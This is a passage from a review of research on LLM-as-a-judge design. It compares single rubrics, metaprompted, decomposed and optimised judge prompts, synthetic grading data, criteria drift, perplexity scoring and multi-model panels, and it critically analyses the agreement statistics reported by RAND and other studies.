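3. GPT-4 sees texts on which the judge and the experts strongly disagreed and revises the criteria.
4. The program tests the revised versions alongside the best drafts and returns the winner.

Giving a model examples of a judge's errors can uncover a rule that nobody wrote down. Given some of the judge's errors on fluency, GPT-4 revised the prompt to say that a summary should have the right format and not be, for example, a list of bullet points. The rank correlation with the experts rose from 0.62 to 0.64.

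The table gives the average rank correlation (ρ) with human scores.

| Texts | No criteria | Drafted criteria | Drafted and revised criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (NewsRoom) | 0.578 | 0.614 | 0.638 |
| Sentences generated from data | 0.344 | 0.369 | 0.382 |
| Factual consistency of summaries | 0.643 | 0.688 | 0.703 |

About two thirds of each gain came from the drafts, and the rest from revising them. But the baseline had no criteria, so the table mostly measures the value of having criteria, not of having a model write them. A better comparison is with G-Eval, whose prompts include definitions written by people. On the SummEval news summaries, AutoCalibrate reached 0.529 and G-Eval 0.514. This difference is much smaller, and the two methods also differ in other ways.

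Liu and colleagues choose the final criteria by their correlation with the expert labels, and they don't describe a separate set of texts for the final test. If they used the same labels to choose the criteria and to test them, the results are somewhat too high.

They also compared drafts whose criteria described a good summary in general terms with drafts whose criteria described each score from 1 to 5. Neither style led to clearly better agreement with the experts, which is a reason to doubt that RAND's demand for exact conditions at every score would help by itself.

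A designer can also give the rewriting model less freedom. In *Through the Judge's Eyes* (2025), the model reads critiques grouped by the rating they go with, summarises them into a rubric and uses it to improve the existing guidelines. It may change only the criteria, so it can't add a persona or a new output format.

### Judges tuned on human grades

Recent projects that tuned a judge on human labels report better agreement with people, but most of their tests are small or noisy. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), researchers worked with an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 to revise a prompt for a judge that accepts or rejects texts. Over about 50 revisions, the judge's agreement with human reviewers (κ) rose from 0.37 to 0.55.

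The researchers also found that κ could change by about 0.13 when they ran the same prompt again. With that much noise, the top-scoring prompt out of many will probably look better than it is. If repeated measurements of a prompt have a standard deviation of 0.04, the best of 50 equally good prompts will look about 0.09 better than it really is. The researchers limited this problem by testing one change at a time and ignoring small changes in κ. They also read the judge's reasoning and rejected revisions that produced the right verdict for the wrong reason, which an automatic search would have kept.

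People also contributed to the gain. They compared the judge's reasoning with the reviewers' notes and wrote guidance for the agent based on what they found.

*Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) describes a simpler method. The researchers had 30 human-graded answers, put examples from 20 of them into the judge's prompt and tested it on the other ten. A measure of how close the judge's scores were to the human ones rose from 0.80 to 0.86, but ten answers are too few to establish a gain of that size. The optimiser also only added graded examples, which a person could have pasted in by hand, and wrote no text of its own.

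Human labels are more useful when the validation cases are collected later than the training cases. In *SPEAR* (2026), an optimiser rewrites prompts for judges that check, among other things, whether a hiring assistant has understood a recruiter's request. The optimiser learns from 94 labelled cases, and the researchers collected the 130 validation cases two weeks later. A prompt that fits only the quirks of the first batch is less likely to do well on the second.

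The labels themselves may be uncertain. For *WER is Unaware* (2025), clinicians rated how much errors in automatic transcripts of conversations with patients would affect a reader's clinical understanding. They agreed on 79% of cases (κ = 0.54) before settling on final labels. The researchers then used GEPA to write the judge's prompt, with different penalties for different mistakes. Such penalties help when some errors are more dangerous than others, but on the disputed cases the optimiser still learns a compromise between clinicians.

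*When Gradients Collide* (2026) warns that optimised prompts inherit the biases of both the annotators and the model, and recommends checking the prompts before using them for sensitive tasks such as hiring. If graders tend to mark down essays in a regional dialect, a prompt that penalises the dialect will match their grades more closely, so an optimiser will favour it.

Some reported gains are in agreement between judges. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini had a κ of 0 with the starting prompt, because the smaller model gave every case the same label. After optimisation with GEPA, κ was 0.745. The new prompt made the judges more consistent with each other but, as with CheckEval's questions about relevance, that doesn't mean they agreed more with people.

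Better wording may also have a limited effect because a judge may not follow it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), not the MT-Bench paper with a similar title, reports a test on 1,000 medical conversations that reversed the meaning of the grading criterion and left the conversation and response unchanged. The verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped in only 16.8% of cases with Gemma and 32.2% with Llama. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria, so some of them may have been faulty. But if a judge often ignores the complete reversal of a criterion, careful rewording is unlikely to have much effect.

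### Grades invented by models

A benchmark may have too few human labels to spare any for tuning. One of RAND's biology benchmarks has only 48 questions. Dev and colleagues therefore tuned their DSPy prompts on synthetic data:

1. GPT-4.1 received a question, the rubric, a target score and some real answers with similar scores, and wrote an answer that should earn the target score.
2. o4-mini graded the answer with the same rubric.
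3. A program kept the answer only if the grade matched the target and the text wasn't too similar to existing ones.
4. An expert looked through the results and corrected any grades that seemed wrong.

This keeps the real benchmark answers out of the tuning, but it also removes difficult cases. If GPT-4.1 writes an essay to merit a 4 and o4-mini gives it a 3, the program discards it. The two models already agree on most of the essays that remain. Human graders might be stricter than both models or care about something else, and an optimiser can't learn this from the models' grades. The expert's corrections add some human judgement, but an expert checking for obvious mistakes will probably accept many grades they wouldn't have given themselves.

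The DSPy prompts did badly in most of RAND's tests. Dev and colleagues suggest that the optimiser overfitted the prompts to the synthetic data, choosing wording that suited the invented answers but not the real ones.

The published prompt for essays has a more basic problem. It tells the judge to give a score from 1 to 4, although the experts used a scale from 1 to 6. All four of its example essays have a score of 3 or 4, and it omits the original rubric's descriptions of each score. A judge that follows this prompt can't give a 5 or a 6, so it will score every essay that experts gave a 6 at least two points too low. This observation comes from the text of the prompt, and Dev and colleagues don't mention it. This problem can't explain the poor results on benchmarks with other scales, but for essays it may matter as much as overfitting.

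A search that tested its prompts on a realistic range of essays should have penalised this prompt heavily. Either the synthetic set had few high-scoring essays or the other candidate prompts were even worse. Either way, a person reading the winning prompt would have noticed the wrong scale immediately.

Removing grades doesn't solve the problem either. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, a model split the rubrics for three datasets into 75 smaller criteria, and five judges applied them. The model then clarified the criteria that caused the most disagreement, up to five per quality. When it could, it added pairs of examples that all five judges had passed or failed, so any mistake the judges shared about those examples became part of the rubric. That may help explain why the judges came to agree more with each other but not with people.

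A clearer rubric may still help human reviewers. In *DETECT* (2025), a study of simplified German texts, a model revised the grading criteria to fix known problems. Reviewers using the revised criteria agreed well on the total score (α = 0.75), and better than reviewers using the original criteria in an earlier study. The researchers caution against comparing the two results directly because the studies used different amounts of data.

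### Criteria that change during grading

Even human labels may not reflect a fixed standard. Shankar and Zamfirescu-Pereira (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, built EvalGen, a tool that helps people write criteria for a model's outputs and turn them into prompts or code. They noticed that people need criteria before they can grade, but grading changes their idea of what the criteria should be. They call this criteria drift. Some criteria also seemed to depend on the outputs people had seen, so nobody could have written them in advance.

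Suppose the Millbrook editor starts with a rule that every statement in a summary must be true. After 40 summaries, she reads one that contains only true statements but wrongly implies that the shopkeepers' warning led to the review, and she fails it as misleading. From then on, she fails any summary that implies a cause the article doesn't mention.

Her first 40 grades now follow a different rule from the rest. If one summary in ten has this fault, she passed about four early ones that she would now fail. An optimiser treats all her grades as correct, so it may search for wording that explains both the early passes and the later failures, or drop the new rule because the early passes look like exceptions.

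Metaprompting before any grading has a bigger problem, because the rule doesn't exist yet. RAND's rewriting model had only the questions and the rubric, so it could have included such a rule only by guessing. A person writing the prompt at that stage would also have had to guess.

One remedy is to delay the final prompt. The editor could grade a first batch, write down the rules she has started to use, and regrade the early summaries before giving them to an optimiser. She would need a new batch for the final test, since her rules came from the old one.

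Another approach is to keep adding criteria while the judge is in use. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) does this while a model is being trained, as comparisons between responses reveal new weaknesses. Some of the new criteria required evidence for claims, and others penalised responses that listed far too many details, a trick that can earn points under a fixed rubric. However, scores from before and after a rubric change aren't comparable, so anyone tracking a model's progress has to grade the old responses again.

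## Which design agrees best with people on the same data?

A single prompt containing the human graders' own rubric usually agrees with people about as well as a more elaborate design, or better. The best evidence is RAND's experiment, which tested plain, divided, rewritten and optimised prompts on the same texts. However, some of the elaborate prompts seem to have been faulty, so the experiment is stronger evidence against using untested prompts than against elaborate designs. In two other studies that varied the amount of detail in the prompt, the choice of judge model usually mattered more than the detail.

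### Five designs on four sets of texts

Dev and colleagues compared five designs:

1. Single rubric: the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one score in one call.
2. Metaprompting: a model rewrites the rubric before grading starts.
3. List of items: the judge checks each item in a separate call, and a program adds up the passes.
4. Criteria decomposition: a model splits the rubric into criteria and subcriteria, the judge scores each one, and a program takes a weighted average.
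5. Prompt optimisation: DSPy searches for the instructions and examples with the least error on synthetic texts.

Experts had already graded all four sets of texts.

| Texts | Number | Scale | Human standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive essays by school students | 235 | 1–6 | Combined score from two or three graders |
| Responses to harmful requests (HarmBench) | 596 | 0–3 | How many of three people said the model had complied |
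| Answers to specialist biology questions | 48 | One point per item, 1–22 items | Average of three biologists |
| Logs of AI agents doing a computational biology task | 70 | 0–6 | Score from one biologist |

The judges were Claude 3.5 Haiku and four OpenAI models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the mini version of each. Dev and colleagues left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because they cost more, take longer and give less repeatable scores.

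The next table gives the normalised mean absolute error ("normalised error" from here on), where lower is better. "Divided" means the list of items for the two biology sets and criteria decomposition for the other two.

| Texts | Judge | Single rubric | Divided | Metaprompted | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | GPT-4.1 | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| Essays | Average of five | 0.129 | 0.156 | 0.135 | 0.258 |
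| Harmful requests | GPT-4.1 | 0.098 | 0.235 | 0.436 | 0.469 |
| Harmful requests | Average of five | 0.119 | 0.257 | 0.454 | 0.205 |
| Biology questions | GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.129 | 0.122 |
| Biology questions | Average of five | 0.168 | 0.146 | 0.182 | 0.215 |
| Agent logs | GPT-4.1 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.133 | 0.188 |
| Agent logs | Average of five | 0.058 | 0.092 | 0.117 | 0.190 |

The single rubric had the lowest error in 14 of the 20 combinations of five judges and four sets of texts, and tied for the lowest in one. With this rubric, GPT-4.1's scores differed from the experts' by about two thirds of a point per essay on average. That was slightly better than three administrative assistants without grading expertise, who graded 141 of the essays with a normalised error of 0.159.

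Some differences between designs are too small to mean much. GPT-4.1's essay errors with the single, divided and metaprompted rubrics are within 0.005 of each other, and their confidence intervals overlap almost completely. The gaps on harmful requests are too large for sampling error to explain. GPT-4.1's 95% confidence interval there is 0.081 to 0.115 with the single rubric and 0.219 to 0.252 with criteria decomposition, the next best design.

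RAND's headline figure, that the single rubric cut errors by 9 to 25 percentage points, compares the main judges with weaker models that also used the single rubric. The weaker models were GPT-4.1 nano on the agent logs and Prometheus, an older model trained for grading, on harmful requests. The figure therefore measures the benefit of a better model rather than a difference between designs. RAND ran no significance tests between designs.

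The report's text is also inconsistent with its tables on the agent logs. In the text, the significant gain from metaprompting is GPT-4.1's, but in the tables it is GPT-4.1 mini's. Mini's error was 0.045, compared with 0.129 for GPT-4.1 nano and 0.133 for GPT-4.1.

### When the list of items helped

Checking items separately helped the weaker judges on the biology questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 0.263 to 0.155, and the errors of GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini fell by 0.016 and 0.027. But GPT-4.1's error rose from 0.120 to 0.144, and GPT-4o's from 0.131 to 0.146. With only 48 answers, only Haiku's improvement clearly looks larger than chance.

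With the list, all five judges had errors between 0.136 and 0.155, so separate checks removed most of the difference between weak and strong judges. This supports RAND's recommendation to consider the list for smaller models or when there are many criteria, and to test it against the single rubric first. On the agent logs, however, every judge, including the small ones, did worse with the list.

Dev and colleagues also found that the list design's error fell as lists got longer, and they suggest that it may work better on long lists than other designs do. Part of that fall is arithmetic, because one wrong verdict shifts the score by the whole scale when a question has one item, but by only a twentieth of it when there are 20. On a long list, some wrong passes and wrong fails also cancel out. In addition, each list length from 17 to 22 items had only one question.

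### Faulty prompts or faulty designs?

On harmful requests, four of the metaprompted judges had errors of 0.436 or 0.437, while GPT-4o had an error of 0.524. It would be odd for four models of different abilities to match so closely by chance. In RAND's significance test, which covered 482 of the responses, the four errors were within 0.0014 of each other. Changing one response's score by one point moves the average error by at most 1 / (3 × 482), or about 0.0007, so the four judges' total errors differed by about two points out of a possible 1,446.

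The most likely explanation is that the four judges gave almost every response the same score. A judge that always gave a 0, for example, would be right about every clear refusal and three points off whenever a model fully complied. This would happen if the rewritten rubric included a condition that almost no response could meet, or if RAND's program couldn't read the output format. Either fault would lie in the prompt rather than the judges, since the same models had errors of only 0.098 to 0.146 with the single rubric.

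The optimised prompts show a similar pattern on the agent logs. Four of the five judges had the same error, 0.188, and their test statistics matched to four decimal places. The prompt probably led all four models to give the same scores, since they would otherwise be unlikely to make identical errors on 70 logs.

Elsewhere, optimisation made little difference or failed badly. On harmful requests, four judges' errors stayed within about 0.03 of their single-rubric levels, but GPT-4.1's rose from 0.098 to 0.469, so the average increase of 0.09 isn't typical of any of the five judges. Testing GPT-4.1's optimised prompt on a few dozen human-graded responses would have revealed the problem.

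On the essays, the wrong scale in the optimised prompt (1–4 instead of 1–6) could explain much of the error. If a judge maps the six grades evenly onto four, an essay that deserves 3.5 gets 2.5, a normalised error of 0.20. GPT-4.1's error was almost the same, at 0.202. The other three OpenAI models had larger errors, from 0.300 to 0.333, so the scale may not be the only problem. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error of 0.137 was almost the same as its error with the single rubric, perhaps because DSPy gave it a different prompt.

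### Weights fitted to invented essays

Dev and colleagues adapted HD-Eval's criteria decomposition but fitted the weights to 85 synthetic essays, whereas HD-Eval used human scores. The table compares the errors on synthetic and real essays for their chosen layout of two criteria with three subcriteria each.

| Judge | Synthetic essays | Real essays |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.090 | 0.142 |
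| GPT-4o mini | 0.109 | 0.167 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.110 | 0.180 |

Errors were more than 50% higher on the real essays than on the synthetic ones. The synthetic essays may have been easier to grade, or the standards of the models that wrote and graded them may have differed from the experts'. Overfitting to particular essays doesn't explain the gap, because the synthetic errors come from cross-validation, which tests the weights on essays left out of the fitting.

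The published weights make the second explanation plausible. In a smaller version of the layout, structure and coherence count for 49% of the score, critical thinking for 28%, evidence for 15%, and language and grammar for 8%. An essay that gets a 5 for everything except language, where it gets a 2 because errors obscure the meaning, has a weighted average of about 4.8. Under the experts' rubric, "one or more" serious weaknesses are enough for a 2, and such errors count as a serious weakness. Experts grading the whole essay might well give it more than a 2, but a weighted average with these weights can barely penalise bad grammar.

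The divided rubric also calls for evidence "from source texts", although the essay task had none. The metaprompted rubric has a similar fault. Human reviewers checked the criteria and weights as part of RAND's procedure and changed nothing.

Harmful requests may be a poor match for criteria decomposition. The main question is whether the model did what the user asked, which RAND split into three criteria with three subcriteria each. A clear refusal should get a 0, but a score above 0 on any positively weighted subcriterion raises the average. A fully compliant response likewise loses points if it falls short on any subcriterion. Both scores could therefore end up too close to the middle even if the judge interprets both responses correctly.

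The single rubric also had an advantage on the essays and the biology sets because the experts had graded with it. Rewriting or dividing it could only move the model away from their standard unless the change made the rubric easier for a model to apply. If the experts had followed grading habits that the rubric left out, a rewrite based on their grades might have done better. But RAND's rewriting model was given no graded answers, and the experts' grades influenced the synthetic tuning data only indirectly.

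### Does a fuller rubric help?

RAND tested whether a model could improve on a complete rubric. Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, tested how much of a rubric the judge needs in the first place. They gave judges three prompts with increasing detail:

1. A generic prompt asks for the quality of the response from 1 (bad) to 5 (very good).
2. A named-criterion prompt adds one word or phrase, such as "logicality".
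3. A full-rubric prompt adds a definition of the criterion and a description of each score.

The test covered 34 criteria from eight datasets of summaries, chatbot replies, stories and solutions to problems. The full rubrics came from the guidelines the human raters had used. Each judge scored each text 20 times, and the final score was the average. The table gives the correlation (Pearson's r) with human ratings.

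| Judge | Generic | Named criterion | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Mistral | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |
| Average | 0.304 | 0.341 | 0.358 |

Naming the criterion raised the average by 0.037, and adding the full rubric raised it by another 0.017. GPT-4 Turbo gained almost nothing from the full rubric, while the two smallest models gained 0.05 to 0.06. The choice of model mattered more than either step. GPT-4 Turbo with the generic prompt beat every other model with a full rubric.

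A full rubric helped more with some texts than others. Compared with only naming the criterion, it raised the correlation from 0.262 to 0.318 and from 0.273 to 0.340 for two sets of stories, and from 0.349 to 0.392 for step-by-step reasoning problems. It hardly changed the correlation for news summaries and chatbot replies.

One reason may be that some criterion names are misleading. In one story dataset, "logicality" means how closely the story follows common sense, and the lowest score is for a story "full of absurd things". A judge given only the name might score the story on whether its arguments are valid. A definition of "fluency" adds less because most models already interpret that word fairly well.

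Dev and colleagues cite these results to help explain why metaprompting didn't improve their judges. The results suggest that detail beyond the rubric is unlikely to help much, but they don't support removing the rubric. Removing it lowered agreement in *RAVEL*, the test of writing tasks described earlier, and in this study it would have made the judges of stories and reasoning worse.

The study may also understate the benefit of a full rubric. Correlation doesn't change when a judge becomes uniformly stricter or more lenient, so a rubric that brought the judge's scores closer to people's in this way would improve RAND's normalised error but not r.

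### Scoring a text by how predictable it is

Murugadoss and colleagues also tried scoring texts with no judge prompt at all. They used perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. The model reads the task and then the response, and assigns a probability to each word (or piece of a word) given everything before it. For a response of N words:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

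If three words have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had chosen among four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity means more predictable text, which the method treats as better text.

Perplexity correlated with human ratings at 0.51 on criteria about how well a text is written and presented, while prompted judges reached 0.44. On the fluency of news summaries, perplexity reached 0.430, while prompting with a full rubric reached 0.312. This makes some sense, since ungrammatical sentences contain unlikely words.

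The size of that lead is doubtful, though. For harmlessness, the correlation between perplexity and human ratings was 1.000. Murugadoss and colleagues suggest that this reflects training against harmful content, but a perfect correlation with human ratings is hard to believe. It can easily happen with very few texts, and with just two, r is always 1 or −1 unless their scores tie. When harmlessness is dropped from the paper's seven criteria of this kind, perplexity's average correlation falls from 0.55 to 0.47, compared with 0.45 for prompts that name the criterion.

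Perplexity did badly when the judge had to check the content. Its correlation on whether a chatbot's reply used the facts it had been given ranged from 0.007 to 0.108, depending on the model, while GPT-4 Turbo reached 0.365 with a named criterion. In the Millbrook summary, "March" would raise the perplexity slightly because the article makes "May" more likely, but an accurate sentence in unusual words could raise it more.

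Perplexity also can't be adjusted to a particular rubric, so it can't replace a judge that has to apply someone's standards. It could flag garbled text with little compute, but this requires a model that provides the probability of each word in an existing text.

### Longer prompts change the kind of error

Both of those experiments used judges that are now old. Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested ten recent reasoning models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, with three levels of prompt detail. The base prompt is a brief instruction, the short in-context prompt adds guidance and three or four examples, and the long one adds detailed principles, steps to follow and more examples.

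The exam-answer task had 60 designs, one for each combination of the ten models, three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort. Each design checked 600 answers, so each prompt produced 12,000 verdicts. The numbers of wrong passes and wrong fails below follow from the published error counts and leniency.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Wrong passes | Wrong fails | Leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 96.6% | 330 | 76 | 81.3% |
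| Short in-context | 96.8% | 283 | 103 | 73.3% |
| Long in-context | 96.0% | 249 | 226 | 52.4% |

The long prompt barely changed accuracy, but leniency fell from 81.3% to 52.4%, mostly because judges rejected more right answers. They wrongly failed three times as many answers as before and wrongly passed about a quarter fewer.

Under the long prompt, the judge must check the reasoning as well as the final answer, and fail a response with a critical error even if the final answer looks plausible. The labels may not reflect this stricter standard, because for most answers the label was the verdict that at least 90% of the 60 designs gave, and only a third of the designs used the long prompt. If they don't, a long-prompt judge would be marked wrong for failing a response with a correct final answer but flawed reasoning. On the 47 answers where the judges disagreed more often and the researchers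 settled the labels by hand, accuracy rose from 61.8% with the base prompt to 66.3% with the long one.

The average effect is small, but it also varies between models. Switching from the base prompt to the long prompt raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's errors from 23 to 76 and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 31 to 78. The other eight models' combined errors fell slightly, from 352 to 321. Someone who used only DeepSeek would therefore conclude that detailed prompts do harm, while someone who used only Gemini 3.7 Flash, whose errors fell from 76 to 63, would conclude that they help.

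### Detail, examples and rating scales

In a second task, the same ten models rated 501 sentences for sentiment and 521 for toxicity. People had already rated these sentences on a scale from 1 to 7, with ten raters per sentence for sentiment and 15 for toxicity. Combining the ten models with the three prompts and four rating scales gives 120 designs for each quality.

The long prompt reduced the average error more for toxicity (from 0.68 points with the base prompt to 0.50) than for sentiment (from 0.39 to 0.36). People agreed less about toxicity (α = 0.68, against 0.86 for sentiment), so the judges probably needed more guidance on what the raters considered toxic.

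The longer prompts included example sentences with scores based on the human ratings, and Vaugrante and Hagendorff chose sentences that the raters had agreed on. As in the tests of division, only one design had received human labels. The gain on toxicity could come mostly from those examples, and adding them to the base prompt might have produced the same gain.

The rating scale also mattered for toxicity. On a scale from −3 to 3, judges rated sentences an average of 0.31 points more toxic than people did. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that judges treated 0 as "neutral", when it was meant to be a middling level of toxicity. Longer prompts reduced this problem by explaining the scale. Most designers could avoid it by choosing a scale that starts at "not toxic".

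Scales from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100 gave slightly smaller errors than scales with seven whole numbers. The human score was an average such as 3.4, which a judge limited to whole numbers can't give. Agreement can be weaker when people also have to choose between more grades. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), a study of short-answer grading with Qwen 2.5-72B, found strong agreement with experts with two grades, but weaker agreement with finer rubrics.

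### Reasoning effort and the choice of model

Lowering the reasoning effort from medium to low made almost no difference on the exam answers. Accuracy went from 96.5% to 96.4%, and leniency from 69.2% to 66.9%. A designer with a similar task could probably save money with the lower setting.

That result may not apply to harder grading. The judges were given the correct answer, so they usually only had to check whether two answers matched. Grading an essay or a long agent log might need more reasoning. The experiment also compared two levels of reasoning and didn't test judges without it, so it can't show how RAND's results would have changed with reasoning models.

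The table compares the average effect of changing one part of the design while keeping the rest the same. "Disputed answers" are the 47 that the researchers labelled by hand.

| Change | Difference in accuracy | Difference in leniency | Verdicts that change | Verdicts that change on disputed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort | 0.1 points | 2.3 points | 2.0% | 13.5% |
| Prompt detail | 0.4 points | 18.1 points | 2.5% | 17.5% |
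| Model | 1.2 points | 23.2 points | 4.1% | 36.5% |

The choice of judge model had the largest effect on every measure. On the disputed answers, accuracy ranged from 34% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 81% for gpt-oss 120b, an open model that was also the most accurate overall. About 97% of Gemini's errors were wrong answers that it marked as correct, perhaps because another Gemini model had written the answers.

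On the rating tasks, the choice of model was less clearly the largest influence. Changing the model shifted the average sentiment rating by 0.08 points, compared with 0.06 for the scale and 0.05 for prompt detail. For toxicity, the choice of scale had the largest effect (0.19 points), with the model and prompt detail both at 0.15. Excluding the −3 to 3 scale reduced the effect of scale choice to 0.07.

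No model was best in every case. On toxicity, GLM-5.3 ranked first in four of the 12 combinations of prompt and scale and ninth in two others. A designer who compares models with only one prompt may therefore pick a model that happens to suit that prompt.

### Averaging three models

Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend combining two or three models because models often err in opposite directions. Averaging three judges built on different models, with prompts and scales free to vary, reduced average bias by 37% for sentiment and 35% for toxicity. When all three used the same prompt and scale, the reductions were 28% and 19%. Most of the benefit came from the first two judges, and adding more than three helped little.

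Some reduction in bias was almost guaranteed, because the bias of an average is the average of the biases, and biases in opposite directions offset each other. If three judges have biases of +0.20, −0.10 and +0.05 points, the average size of their biases is about 0.12, but the combined bias is only 0.05. If all three had rated too high, the combined bias would equal the average size.

The gain is also small in absolute terms. A 37% cut in the sentiment bias reduces it from about 0.07 points to 0.04 on a seven-point scale. These figures describe the average over all the sentences, not the error on each one, so they don't show that a panel would judge an individual text much better. But bias matters more than the error on each sentence when estimating the average toxicity of a chatbot's replies.

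### Where the three studies agree

All three studies suggest that a designer should start with a capable model and a clear rubric. In most tests, extra detail improved agreement little if at all on average, and its effects varied between models. Detail did help in some cases in each study: the list of items for Claude 3.5 Haiku, full rubrics for stories and reasoning, and longer prompts with examples for toxicity. In each case, the judge was weak or people's standard was hard to guess from a short instruction.

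The studies added different kinds of detail, however. RAND's rewritten rubrics added a persona, new rules and invented examples. Murugadoss and colleagues added the raters' own definitions, and Vaugrante and Hagendorff added examples with known labels. The invented material did worst, probably because it was the least connected to the people whose grades the judge had to match.

None of the three studies compared the designs when all of them had the same human-graded examples. Prompt optimisation should do best in that case, and Marcheggiani and colleagues made that comparison for task decomposition. RAND's optimiser learned from synthetic texts that models had graded and an expert had only checked for mistakes, so its poor results are weak evidence of how an optimiser would perform with a few hundred real texts graded by people.

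The most elaborate designs also haven't been tested on the newest models. RAND tested division, metaprompting and optimisation on older models without extended reasoning, while Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested recent reasoning models but none of those three designs. Their texts were sentences and exam answers, which are much simpler to grade than an essay or an agent log. A strong reasoning model may already check a rubric item by item before it gives a score, and separate calls would then add less than they did for Claude 3.5 Haiku. It may also follow a faulty rubric more closely, which would make a bad rewrite more harmful.

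None of the studies tested the effect of an expert role on its own, and none tested pairwise judging. They mostly used one wording for each level of detail, although Thomas and colleagues found that paraphrasing alone can change agreement a lot. A fairer test would run RAND's five designs on current models, with several wordings of each design and the same graded examples for all of them. It would also try each prompt on a few texts first to catch faults such as a missing score.
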